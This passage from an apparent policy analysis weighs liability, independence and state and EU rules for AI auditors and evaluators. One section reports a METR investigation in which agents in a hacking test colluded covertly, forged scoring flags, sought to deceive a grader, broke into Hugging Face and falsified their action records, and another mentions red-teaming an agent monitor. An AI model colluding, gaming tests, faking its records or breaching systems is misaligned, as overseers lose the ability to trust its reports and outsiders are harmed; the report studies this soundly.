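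Lawmakers would be guessing at how liability affects the quality of testing. Justice Stanley Mosk, dissenting in *Artiglio*, warned that limiting researchers' liability might encourage good work but might equally remove a deterrent against bad work. He wanted judges to see an empirical analysis of the costs and benefits before granting such a limit, and noted that none seemed to exist. For AI evaluators, the testing incidents are among the first evidence such an analysis could use, but most of the details are still confidential.

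## What a clean report is worth under each arrangement

A report can give a relying party, such as a bank or a customer, two things. The first is a better idea of how likely the developer's claim is to be false. The second is a kind of insurance, because the relying party may be able to recover money from the assessor if the report was wrong. An accounting firm's opinion is supposed to provide both. Model evaluators currently offer almost no insurance, so the value of their reports depends on the information.

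### What investors get from an audit

Accounting researchers have tried to work out whether investors care more about an auditor's reputation or its ability to pay claims. This is difficult in the United States because the largest firms have the best reputations and the most money. Clients who leave a disgraced firm may have lost faith in its work or in its ability to pay.

*Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) uses a cleaner test from Japan, where investors could hardly ever sue auditors. ChuoAoyama, the Japanese affiliate of PwC, had audited Kanebo, a cosmetics company that overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years. In May 2006 the regulator ordered ChuoAoyama to suspend its audits for two months, and about a quarter of its clients left. Larger companies and those with more room to grow, which had the most to gain from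 credible accounts, were more likely to leave. The companies that left straight after the announcement did not follow their old audit partners to new firms, which suggests they wanted better audits.

So reputation can matter even where nobody sues. But these clients left after prosecutors had charged three ChuoAoyama auditors, the three had admitted their part in the fraud, and the regulator had punished the whole firm. Few industries produce such clear evidence of bad work. Skinner and Srinivasan also say that most earlier research gives, at best, mixed support to the idea that reputation drives audit quality.

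Deumes, Meuwissen and colleagues (2010), in *The Value of Audit*, asked 171 financial analysts about companies they followed. The analysts had much more confidence in the audited accounts than they said they would have had in the same accounts without an audit. A body representing the six largest accounting networks commissioned the study. The study measured confidence, which can be misplaced, and its introduction cites a critic's complaint that many banks collapsed or needed rescue soon after receiving clean opinions.

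American shareholders get less insurance from an audit than they used to. Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan (2020), in *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability*, found that shareholders were suing auditors less often, judges were dismissing more of the cases, and settlements had declined. Better auditing could not explain all of this. In *Janus* (2011), the Supreme Court held that under Rule 10b-5 private investors can sue only whoever had ultimate authority over a false statement, and the researchers found strong evidence that the ruling significantly reduced auditors' legal exposure.

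In March 2026 Deloitte agreed to finalize a $34 million settlement with shareholders of Scana, which had abandoned a nuclear power project. Bloomberg Government's *Investors Give Courts Fresh Look in Bid to Hold Auditors Liable* (2026) ranks this among the largest settlements in an auditor class action in a decade. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimate that corporate fraud cost American shareholders $830 billion in 2021 alone, more than 24,000 times as much. The comparison is crude because auditors were to blame for only some of that loss, but most of an audit's value to shareholders must still come from the information it provides and the fraud it discourages, rather than from settlements.

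### Three assessors

Suppose 100 developers each claim that their model cannot help a novice break into a company's network, and 20 of the claims are false. If assessors never raise false alarms, the 80 developers with true claims all get clean reports. A skilled and candid assessor that finds 80% of problems exposes 16 of the false claims and misses 4. It therefore issues 84 clean reports, of which 4 are wrong, so a clean report lowers the chance that a claim is false from 20% to 4.8%.

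If *p* is the chance that the claim is false before the assessment, and *r* is the share of false claims that the assessor both finds and reports, the chance that the claim is false after a clean report is:

*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*)

The table compares this assessor with one that is equally skilled but suppresses half of what it finds, and with one that is candid but finds only 30% of problems. The last column assumes a customer who would lose $10 million if the claim were false.

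| Assessor | False claims reported, out of 20 | Clean reports, out of 100 | Chance the claim is false after a clean report | Customer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | none | 20% | $2.00 million |
| Skilled and candid | 16 | 84 | 4.8% | $0.48 million |
| Skilled, suppresses half | 8 | 92 | 13.0% | $1.30 million |
| Candid, finds 30% | 6 | 94 | 14.9% | $1.49 million |

The candid assessor who finds 30% resembles an accounting firm that is new to AI. The firm follows every independence rule and signs its name, but its staff do not know how to draw out a dangerous ability. It already reports what it finds, so making it more accountable would help only if that led it to hire better testers.

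The skilled assessor who suppresses half the problems leaves the customer in nearly the same position, except that somebody knows about the suppressed problems, so they may still come out. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees, the media and industry regulators played a larger part in exposing fraud than investors, the SEC or auditors did. An evaluator's employee can leak a finding that the evaluator suppressed, which wouldn't be possible if everyone had missed the problem.

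The less skilled assessor's customer would have to recover 68% of its losses through insurance to be as well off as the customer of the skilled and candid assessor who owes nothing. That customer would also have to prove negligence. If competent assessors generally find only 30% of problems, an assessor who finds 30% has met the standard of care, and the customer recovers nothing. Liability therefore compensates customers least where the whole field is bad at finding problems.

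### Where real assessments differ

Financial auditors may be closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top. Dyck and colleagues used the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud goes unnoticed. The collapse forced about a fifth of large listed companies to find a new auditor, and the new auditors, journalists and investors had reason to look hard at them. Auditors exposed frauds that had begun before the collapse more than three times as often at these companies as at others. Earlier studies support the assumption that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. If that is right, auditors in normal times expose at most 29% of the fraud they would expose under close scrutiny.

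Dyck and colleagues also estimate that 10% of large listed companies commit alleged securities fraud in an average year. If auditors caught 29% of it, a clean opinion would lower the chance of fraud from 10% to 7.3%. This calculation is rough because the two estimates use different definitions of fraud. The Andersen episode suggests that skill depends partly on effort, because accountants with ordinary training found much more once they had a strong reason to look.

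In practice, assessors also raise false alarms. If the skilled and candid assessor wrongly reported a problem with 10% of true claims, a clean report would leave a 5.3% chance that the claim was false, hardly more than with no false alarms. But a third of the assessor's adverse reports would be wrong, and developers could fairly complain about those.

Readers also seldom know whether an assessor is candid. If a reader thinks a skilled assessor is equally likely to be candid or to suppress half of its findings, a clean report leaves a 9.1% chance that the claim is false. That chance would be 4.8% if the reader knew the assessor was candid, so readers trust a candid assessor's clean report less than it deserves. Independence rules and professional discipline can help even if they don't change the candid assessor's behaviour, because they give strangers a reason to believe its reports.

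The example also treats the 20% as fixed, although developers may make fewer false claims if they expect someone to check. Audit committee members told Deumes and colleagues that they valued auditors for preventing errors, often more than for correcting them. If an accounting firm that finds only 30% of problems deterred half of the false claims, its clean reports would leave a 7.2% chance that a claim was false, much lower than with the skilled assessor who suppresses half of their findings. A firm whose adverse opinion has legal consequences is more likely to deter false claims than an evaluator whose findings a developer may ignore.

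Finally, the table gives every false claim equal weight. An assessor who wants to please the developer would probably suppress the most damaging half of its findings, so the 13.0% may understate the harm.

### What supports a finding that nobody insures

Without liability, readers have to judge an evaluator's candour and skill from what it publishes. Published methods help them judge skill, because an outside expert who can read the prompts, scoring rules and failed attempts can estimate whether the evaluator would have found a problem if there had been one. They help less with candour, because an evaluator can describe its method carefully and still be selective about which results it reports.

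A second team that repeats an evaluation can find problems the first team missed or suppressed. But nearly every public benchmark result comes from only one party, and outsiders rarely get the access to an unreleased model that the first team had.

Adverse findings are the most direct evidence of candour. In the example, the candid assessor publishes a problem in 16% of its assessments and the suppressing one in 8%. A reader who first thought the two equally likely should, after one adverse report, think the assessor twice as likely to be candid as suppressing. If the same assessor's next report is clean, the chance of a false claim is then 7.7% instead of 9.1%. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report therefore makes its favourable conclusions about other companies somewhat more credible. A record with no adverse findings is weaker evidence of suppression, because a candid assessor would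 produce ten clean reports in a row 17% of the time, compared with 43% for the suppressing one.

Reputation would reward this behaviour if readers kept track of it. The clients who left ChuoAoyama are an encouraging example, but Dyck and colleagues concluded from their fraud cases that reputational incentives generally seem weak, except for journalists who break a large story. Financial rewards and access to information mattered more. Most evaluators have some access to information, but nobody pays them extra for finding a problem.

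### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much these substitutes can achieve. It covers the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read or analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

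OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, called the flag. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. They then worked out how to generate any flag without hacking anything, within four hours according to Greenblatt's (2026) own summary of the joint work, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

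Agents avoided this trick because they expected a grader to read their records and reject flags obtained improperly. OpenAI had not set up any such check. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the imaginary grader, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some also learned to falsify their records to show one command while the computer ran another. METR found this in about 7% of the records, always in small and obvious tests.

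This is a serious adverse finding about a leading developer's models, published within seven weeks of the attack. METR also tested whether its evidence was complete, much as an auditor picks deliveries from a warehouse log and checks that each one appears in the accounts. It picked 100 messages at random and searched the agents' records for the action that had written each one. It concluded that its records covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the messages in the period, though with gaps in what each agent did.

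METR published its limits as plainly as its findings:

- OpenAI and METR agreed seven questions in advance, one of them at OpenAI's request. They excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's response was adequate.
- OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using such message boards since May, and went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
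- METR could not test the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either.
- There was too much material to read, so METR relied on AI agents for much of the analysis. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the other 5% of the attackers. METR found that they made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying, and it could not rule out deliberate deception.
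- OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general terms of the exercise. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions without a note in the text.

METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier acknowledged that fully investigating such an incident could take weeks or months.

METR had no power to compel evidence from OpenAI, but it got more by noting in its draft reports what was missing. OpenAI originally agreed to two days. It invited the team back in early August to clear up questions raised in the first draft, and again in mid-August after the second draft noted that the data were incomplete. METR got most of the records on the last visit, and it substantially revised its report each time.

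The report therefore contains a lot of information about what the agents did but little about whether it will happen again. A business customer deciding whether to trust OpenAI's safeguards would find no criticism of them and could easily mistake METR's silence for approval.

### Grading the depth of an assessment

A standard label for an audit's depth could make that mistake less likely. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of one system. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the company, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes safety decisions.

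AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to soon reach AAL-2, which requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. At AAL-4 the auditor could rule out material deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. AAL-4 is a higher standard than ordinary financial audits have to meet, given how much corporate fraud seems to go undetected.

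METR's investigation would be hard to grade. METR had deeper access to raw reasoning and internal staff than most outside evaluators get, but it investigated only one episode and sometimes had to take OpenAI's word, for example that the records were unredacted. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which a reader treats the assessment of one part as if it covered the risk of the whole. With an AAL-1 label, the business customer would at least have known that the work did not cover OpenAI as a company.

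A higher level should mean that the auditor finds more of the problems in the earlier example, but it does not give a reader anyone to sue. It also would not guarantee that the auditor reports the problems, which is why the proposal pairs the levels with rules on independence.

### More careful, or quieter

People who want evaluators to face liability argue that it would make them work harder and resist pressure. The best evidence that evaluators need help resisting pressure is in METR's own report. METR discloses in a footnote that it knew its conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, but developers already create pressure to stay silent. If misled readers could sue, an evaluator would have a reason to push back,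 and could cite that risk when a developer asked it to soften a paragraph.

Opponents of liability expect evaluators' lawyers to discourage publication too. A liable evaluator is safest if it publishes nothing, and next safest if it gives its report only to the developer, under a contract that caps damages. The Pennsylvania court in the beryllium case rewarded that choice. A small evaluator that could not buy insurance might stop testing for the most serious dangers, where a mistake would cost the most.

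Both effects could occur together, and a modest shift to private assessments could outweigh the gain in detection. Suppose liability raised the skilled and candid assessor's detection rate from 80% to 90%. Among 100 developers, readers would learn of 18 of the 20 false claims instead of 16. If more than one assessment in nine became private as a result, readers would learn of fewer than 16.

The value of a clean report depends heavily on who can sue the assessor. If readers can sue over a clean report that proves wrong, the assessor protects itself by finding fault more often. Suppose it now catches 90% of false claims but also objects to 30% of true ones. A claim with a clean report then has only a 3.4% chance of being false, but most adverse reports are wrong, and developers and readers will learn to ignore them. If developers can sue over false alarms, the assessor protects itself by keeping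 quiet, and the chance that a claim with a clean report is false returns to 13.0%, as with the suppressing assessor. American free speech law would make developers' suits hard to win, however.

There is little evidence from accounting. Finance chiefs and audit committee members told Deumes and colleagues that auditors' letters to management were getting thinner every year, and that discussions had become more formal and less informative. This fits the opponents' prediction, although the interviewees did not blame lawsuits. Auditors' exposure in American courts fell after *Janus*, so researchers could compare audits before and after the ruling to see whether auditors became less careful or more frank. Honigsberg and colleagues asked a different question, which was why the lawsuits declined.

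The two sides disagree mainly about honest mistakes. Few people would defend an evaluator that knew of a serious problem and published a clean report. A rule that made evaluators liable for concealing known problems, but not for missing them, would deter suppression without giving candid evaluators much reason to withdraw. When a developer blocks important details from publication, the rule would also have to require the evaluator to state that something important is missing. Such a rule would not help the customer of the assessor who finds only 30% of problems, because that assessor misses problems but does not conceal them.

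## Laws that set duties for AI auditors

In 2026 Illinois and California enacted laws that set duties for auditors of AI companies. Illinois requires the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. California does not require audits but regulates whoever performs them. No federal law requires these audits or regulates the auditors, though members of Congress have drafted bills, including the FRONTIER Act.

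### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. The rest of the Act closely follows earlier laws in California and New York, which require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

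Illinois's AI safety law requires frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to retain an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with it and their internal controls for compliance. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

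The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs. Its report must cover the following, according to an analysis of the bill in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026):

- whether the developer substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation;
- a detailed assessment of its internal controls, including whether it gave senior staff the authority to carry them out;
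- the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages such conflicts;
- the method, and the kind of information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can read the full report. Everyone else gets a high-level summary that the developer publishes on its website, so the audited company controls what most relying parties see.

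Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is negligible. The audit covers the developer's past conduct, so a developer does not need a favourable report before it releases a model.

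### California regulates the auditors

California legislators have repeatedly proposed audit requirements and then removed them. A draft of SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI law, would have required large developers to hire an auditor each year, and drafts of bills on health care and companion chatbots had similar clauses, according to the Assembly committee. In July 2026 the committee noted that no such requirement for AI systems had yet become state law.

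California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on this subject on 9 September 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the first. From 1 January 2029, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct" a covered AI audit in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. Applicants must list the laws under which they audit, any certifications they hold and the standards they apply, and explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. The agency publishes these details with a notice that it does not endorse any auditor. The law does not require the agency to test applicants' competence before registering them, so registration is closer to a public directory with rules attached than to an accountant's licence.

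The rules themselves are fairly strict. A registered auditor:

- may not have a financial, business or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although reasonable pay for the audit does not count by itself;
- may not audit a system, process or control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client;
- may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit;
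- must put together a team with the skills the audit needs;
- must keep its reports and the supporting documents for at least ten years;
- may not prevent its employees from reporting violations to the authorities, or punish them for it.

The ban on self-review would probably stop Apollo Research from installing its monitoring tool at a developer and then auditing that tool for compliance with state law. Apollo could argue that it designed the tool for customers in general, but installing it for one of them looks like implementation.

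A 2025 draft would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law only forbids people working on an audit to seek or accept a job with the client, so they can apply as soon as their work on it ends. The law also doesn't limit how much of an auditor's revenue can come from one client.

An auditor must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access it was given, much as an accountant would qualify an opinion. But the law only requires the auditor to give the report to the audited company, so outsiders will not learn about those gaps unless the company publishes the report or another law requires its disclosure.

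Licensed accountants must also register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on reports and independence if they comply with the state's accountancy law, the AICPA's code of conduct and its attestation standards, which govern assurance work outside financial audits. If the agency finds a violation by an accountant, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures. For other auditors, the agency itself can investigate a complaint, remove them from the registry after giving them a chance to respond, and refer them to the Attorney General.

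### A voluntary title for verifiers

The second law, SB 813, lets the same agency designate independent verification organizations (IVOs). *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney) describes the framework as voluntary. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and the criteria for granting and withdrawing designation, according to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Summaries that mention a seven-member state commission describe an earlier draft.

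An applicant must show expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system and propose the benchmarks and methods it would use. An IVO may charge a developer market rates but may not accept payment that depends on the result, and it must reach its conclusions free of the developer's control. The agency must consider whether to revoke an IVO's designation for cybersecurity lapses, poor records, conflicts of interest or misleading reports. Each IVO also reports annually on its methods and on funding changes that bear on its independence.

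Nobody has to hire an IVO. A developer would do so because customers or insurers value the title, or because it might help in court.

Connecticut is being more tentative, with a pilot programme for IVOs. The pilot could produce evidence that California's permanent framework will lack at the start, if someone repeats a sample of the verifiers' tests, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings. Without such checks, it would show only that organizations are willing to apply for the title and developers to hire them.

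### Two European models

The European Union has required outside audits of large online services since 2023. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so an AI model falls under it only as part of such a service. Each company pays for a yearly audit of its compliance with the Act. The auditor gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Supporting rules from the European Commission require reasonable assurance, the level that accountants give on financial statements.

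Article 37 contains several independence rules familiar from accounting. An audit firm may not sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. It may not audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years or accept a fee that depends on the result. The Commission can demand information from the auditors and fine them up to 1% of annual turnover if they give misleading answers. It can fine platforms up to 6% of turnover for breaking the Act. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum would be $30 million, ten times the highest penalty in Illinois.

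Big accounting firms did most of the first audits under Article 37, but X hired FTI Consulting, and the Wikimedia Foundation hired Holistic AI, a specialist company. The EU therefore allows technical firms and accountants to compete for the same work under the same independence rules, while California does not.

The EU's AI Act uses notified bodies, private organizations that a member state designates to check products against the law. TÜV Rheinland was a notified body for medical devices when it approved the quality system of the company that made the faulty breast implants. Article 31 bars notified bodies from designing, selling or using the high-risk AI systems they assess, and from consultancy that would conflict with their independence. They must also take out "appropriate liability insurance", unless the member state accepts the liability or does the assessment itself.

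Notified bodies will check only some high-risk systems, such as AI in certain medical devices and machinery, and certain biometric systems. Most providers of other high-risk systems will assess their own. Most of these duties do not apply yet. Notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models like GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice agree to use independent outside evaluators for the riskiest of these models, with some exceptions, but Article 31, including its insurance duty, does not cover those evaluators.

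| Law | Who may assess | Independence | Standard of work | Oversight | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An outside party with expertise in frontier AI safety | No financial interest; the report discloses conflicts | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | Attorney General enforces the Act and can read reports | Act gives nobody a private right to sue |
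| California AB 1405 | Anyone who registers, from 2029 | No impairing ties, no self-review, 12-month rule for former client staff | Widely recognized industry standards, where they exist; accountants use their own | State agency; Board of Accountancy for accountants | Not mentioned |
| California SB 813 | IVOs, which the agency designates | Free of the developer's control; no fees that depend on the result | Methods the IVO proposes and the agency reviews | Agency can suspend or end the designation | Not mentioned for assessors; an audit is evidence in claims over harm |
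| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Organizations with proven expertise and ethics | Limits on other services, ten-year maximum, no fees that depend on the result | Reasonable assurance | Commission can question and fine auditors | Left to national law |
| EU AI Act, Article 31 | Notified bodies, which member states designate | No part in designing or selling the systems; no conflicting consultancy | The Act's assessment procedures | National authorities can suspend or withdraw designation | Compulsory insurance; claims left to national law |

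### When an evaluation becomes a "covered AI audit"

Whether California's registration rule applies to METR or Apollo depends on whether their work counts as a covered AI audit. A covered audit is one "conducted to assess internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company has put in place for an AI model and needs in order to comply with state law. The 2025 draft covered only audits that a state statute required, and California required so few that hardly anyone would have had to enrol. The enacted wording also covers audits that companies commission voluntarily.

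METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon seems to fall outside the definition, because it measured the model's ability rather than a control that OpenAI put in place. The same applies when an evaluator asks a model to break into a test network 50 times.

METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents, and that work is much harder to classify. The monitor is an internal control. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so if Anthropic's framework relied on the monitor, running it would arguably be necessary for compliance with state law. The definition refers to controls that are necessary for compliance and does not require the auditor to reach a conclusion about the law, so it could cover METR's work even if METR was only looking for weaknesses. On that reading, METR would have to register before repeating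 the exercise for a developer in California after 2028.

METR's better argument is that AB 1405 never defines "audit". An accountant would not call it an audit when a team attacks a monitor and reports the weaknesses it finds, because the team has not measured anything against agreed criteria. The agency can adopt regulations, and it would be sensible to settle whether such work counts before 2029, since evaluators and developers might otherwise avoid the safeguard tests that regulators most want.

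Registration would be easy for evaluators to complete but possibly expensive. The agency has estimated the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, and the law lets it set fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 100 auditors registered and fees covered the full cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. An accounting firm could absorb that, but a small nonprofit might stop testing safeguards.

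An evaluator that ignored the rule might face few consequences. For violations by registered auditors, the law provides for removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General, but it specifies no penalty for someone who never registered. The state would have to use more general laws, such as its ban on unlawful business practices.

SB 813 suits evaluators better, because an IVO's expertise is in assessing risks and identifying ways to measure them. An IVO must be an "AI auditor", which the law defines as someone who conducts a covered audit, but another clause lets an IVO register without auditing compliance with state law. That clause would be pointless if only compliance auditors could apply, so METR could probably become an IVO based on its model evaluations.

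### Whose auditing standards?

An auditor in Illinois must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a settled term in American accounting for the AICPA's standards for auditing financial statements. An auditor cannot apply most of these standards to a developer's safety controls, because they cover tasks such as confirming what customers owe and testing for misstated revenue.

The AICPA's attestation standards would fit much better. An accountant can already use them to examine whether a company complied with specified legal requirements, which is nearly what Illinois requires. But these standards cover how to gather and weigh evidence, and an accountant who followed them could still misjudge whether a developer's test for biological risks was sound.

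The broadest reading would include whatever careful AI auditors use, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI, AEF-1 on evaluators' independence, and the International Network's guidance on automated testing. The phrase "best practices" supports this reading, as does the requirement for technical expertise in frontier AI safety, which would make little sense if legislators had meant only accountants. But under this reading, an auditor could choose whichever texts suited its method, because many of them are new, voluntary or incomplete.

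A court would probably combine the last two readings. It would expect planning, evidence, records and a reasoned conclusion, as attestation standards do, and look to AI specialists for the content of the tests. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarizes the bill as directing the state's emergency management agency to issue guidance in consultation with the Attorney General. If that guidance named acceptable standards before 2028, the first auditors would not have to guess which ones to follow. It would also help anyone who later had to prove that an auditor fell short of the standard of care.

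### Could METR or an accounting firm sign in Illinois?

METR easily has the technical expertise. It takes no payment for risk assessments, and the free tokens it receives from developers are not an ownership stake, though it would have to explain them when disclosing conflicts of interest. The kind of work is a harder problem, because the Act requires a check on a company's compliance with each of its legal duties, including paperwork such as incident reports and published frameworks, while METR has built its methods around testing models and reviewing arguments about risk.

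METR would also have to drop the disclaimer of formal oversight that it attached to its GPT-5.6 Sol report, because a lead auditor cannot sensibly certify the results of a legally required audit and also say that nobody should rely on it for accountability. METR could qualify, but it would have to become a different sort of organization to do the work, and it may not want to.

A large accounting firm knows how to run a compliance examination, document its work and sign a conclusion, but it also has to show expertise in frontier AI safety. Hiring a few machine learning engineers might not be enough, since the Act requires demonstrated competence. The firm could subcontract to an evaluator, but a court or regulator would then have to decide whether the evaluator's expertise counts toward that requirement.

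An audit firm may find the independence requirement harder to meet than it expects. Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would give Anthropic's Claude to more than 470,000 staff, but buying a developer's product on ordinary terms would not usually threaten independence. Reselling is riskier because a reseller earns more when the developer's product sells well. PwC began reselling ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024, and if Illinois treats that income as a financial interest, PwC could not audit OpenAI under the Act.

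The answer might be different in California. An auditor that is not an accountant would have to consider whether the reselling deal could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. An accounting firm would apply the AICPA's code, which bars this kind of joint arrangement with a client under examination if it is material to either side. A reselling contract worth a few million dollars might be immaterial to both PwC and OpenAI, in which case PwC could keep the work.

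The two sets of rules also differ on former employees. Suppose an engineer who ran a developer's safeguards leaves in March 2029, and an auditor wants her to work on the audit of the developer's 2029 controls, which starts in May 2030. A specialist AI audit company could assign her, because more than 12 months have passed since she left. An accounting firm could not, because the AICPA's code bars people from an examination that covers any period when the client employed them. The accountants' rule is more sensible here, since the engineer would be judging work she did herself from January to March 2029.

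### Can an injured outsider sue the auditor?

None of these laws gives an outsider a new right to sue an auditor. According to LegiScan's summary, the Illinois bill creates no private right of action, meaning nobody can sue simply because someone broke the Act. The California laws do not address the question, and the state's courts generally infer such a right only if the legislature clearly intended one. The Digital Services Act lets users claim compensation from platforms that break it, but not from the platforms' auditors.

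Outsiders can still sue under ordinary negligence law, and the new statutes may help them a little. For example, a patient injured when a criminal used a model to shut down her hospital's computers has to show, under section 324A of the Restatement, that the auditor should have recognized its work as necessary to protect other people. That is easier to show when a legislature has ordered the audit as a safeguard against catastrophic harm.

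Her claim would then also depend on what the auditor undertook to do. An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer followed the Act and its own published framework. If the developer faithfully followed a poor framework, the auditor could truthfully report compliance without ever having promised that the model was safe. She would have a better case if the developer had skipped a test that its framework required and the auditor had missed it.

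California's Evidence Code presumes that people were careless if they violated a statute, the violation caused an injury of the kind the statute was meant to prevent, and the injured person belonged to the group the statute was meant to protect. A patient could use this presumption against an auditor that violated a statute by reviewing its own work, but she would have to prove that an independent auditor would have found the flaw and that the developer would have fixed it. The presumption does not create a duty of care, so she would also need section 324A.

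An AI auditor's liability also depends on its profession. The Illinois Public Accounting Act protects accountants from claims by people outside their contracts unless the accountants committed fraud or knew that the client primarily intended the work to benefit or influence the person suing. If a court treated an AI audit as an accountant's professional service, the patient could rarely recover damages from an accounting firm. METR, a small nonprofit, has no such statutory protection, so it could face a lawsuit that an accounting firm with thousands of partners would escape for the same careless audit.

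Europe's insurance duty addresses a different weakness, that a claimant who wins may have nothing to collect. It does not help anyone prove a claim. As in the breast implant cases, national courts will decide whether a notified body is liable. Neither California statute requires insurance, and SB 813 does not list it among the minimum criteria for an IVO, though the agency could add it.

### What an audit does for the developer

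If someone sues a company that makes, modifies or uses AI and claims that a system caused harm, SB 813 as enacted counts an audit as evidence if it followed one of the standards identified under the law. Such an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the wording GovBuddy gives. The version McNerney introduced in 2025 would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims.

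Whether the law treats an audit as conclusive or only as evidence affects what kind of audit a developer wants to buy. Suppose the injured patient claims $10 million from the developer and has a 50% chance of winning, so the developer's expected loss is $5 million. If a good audit persuades some juries and cuts her chance to 40%, it saves the developer $1 million on average. If the law made audits conclusive, even a lenient one would save the full $5 million. Under the enacted rule, the patient's lawyer can show the jury that the auditor had ten days and no access to the unrestricted model, so a poor audit is worth less to the developer than a good one.

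The clause refers to standards "identified under this chapter", but the agency has to identify existing standards only as part of writing the criteria for designating IVOs. An earlier draft would have had a state commission publish standards for the audits themselves. Until the agency publishes something that an auditor can follow, nobody will know which audits qualify. An audit outside the clause could still be admitted under the ordinary rules of evidence, so the clause may matter more as a signal to judges than as a new right.

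An audit can also hurt the developer in a lawsuit. AB 1405 requires the auditor to list each deficiency and, where appropriate, describe measures that would reasonably address it. If the auditor warned that a monitor missed a certain kind of attack and the developer did nothing, that page would be valuable evidence for the patient. The ten-year retention rule makes it more likely that the page still exists. Developers may respond by having their lawyers commission the audit and claiming legal privilege over it, which the law does not address.

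A developer that never had an audit is not liable for that reason alone, because SB 813 does not require audits or create liability solely for failing to meet a standard. But a jury could decide that a careful company would have had one. The court in The T.J. Hooper reasoned similarly about tugs without working radios. The argument becomes stronger as more competitors hire auditors.

In the EU, a revised product liability directive covers software and applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. A certificate does not protect the manufacturer from claims over a defective product. Courts presume that a product was defective if it did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the injury that occurred. The directive lets injured people sue manufacturers and certain other companies in the supply chain, but not notified bodies.

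### Objections from business and accountants

Software and technology companies opposed AB 1405 as premature. The Business Software Alliance (BSA 2025) argued that AI auditing was immature, that the bill would cut short work on global standards, and that companies' own impact assessments were a better tool. In 2026 it added that the state was choosing a solution before it had identified the problem. Anthropic, which would face stricter auditors under the new rules, supported the bill as a way to build a supply of qualified auditors.

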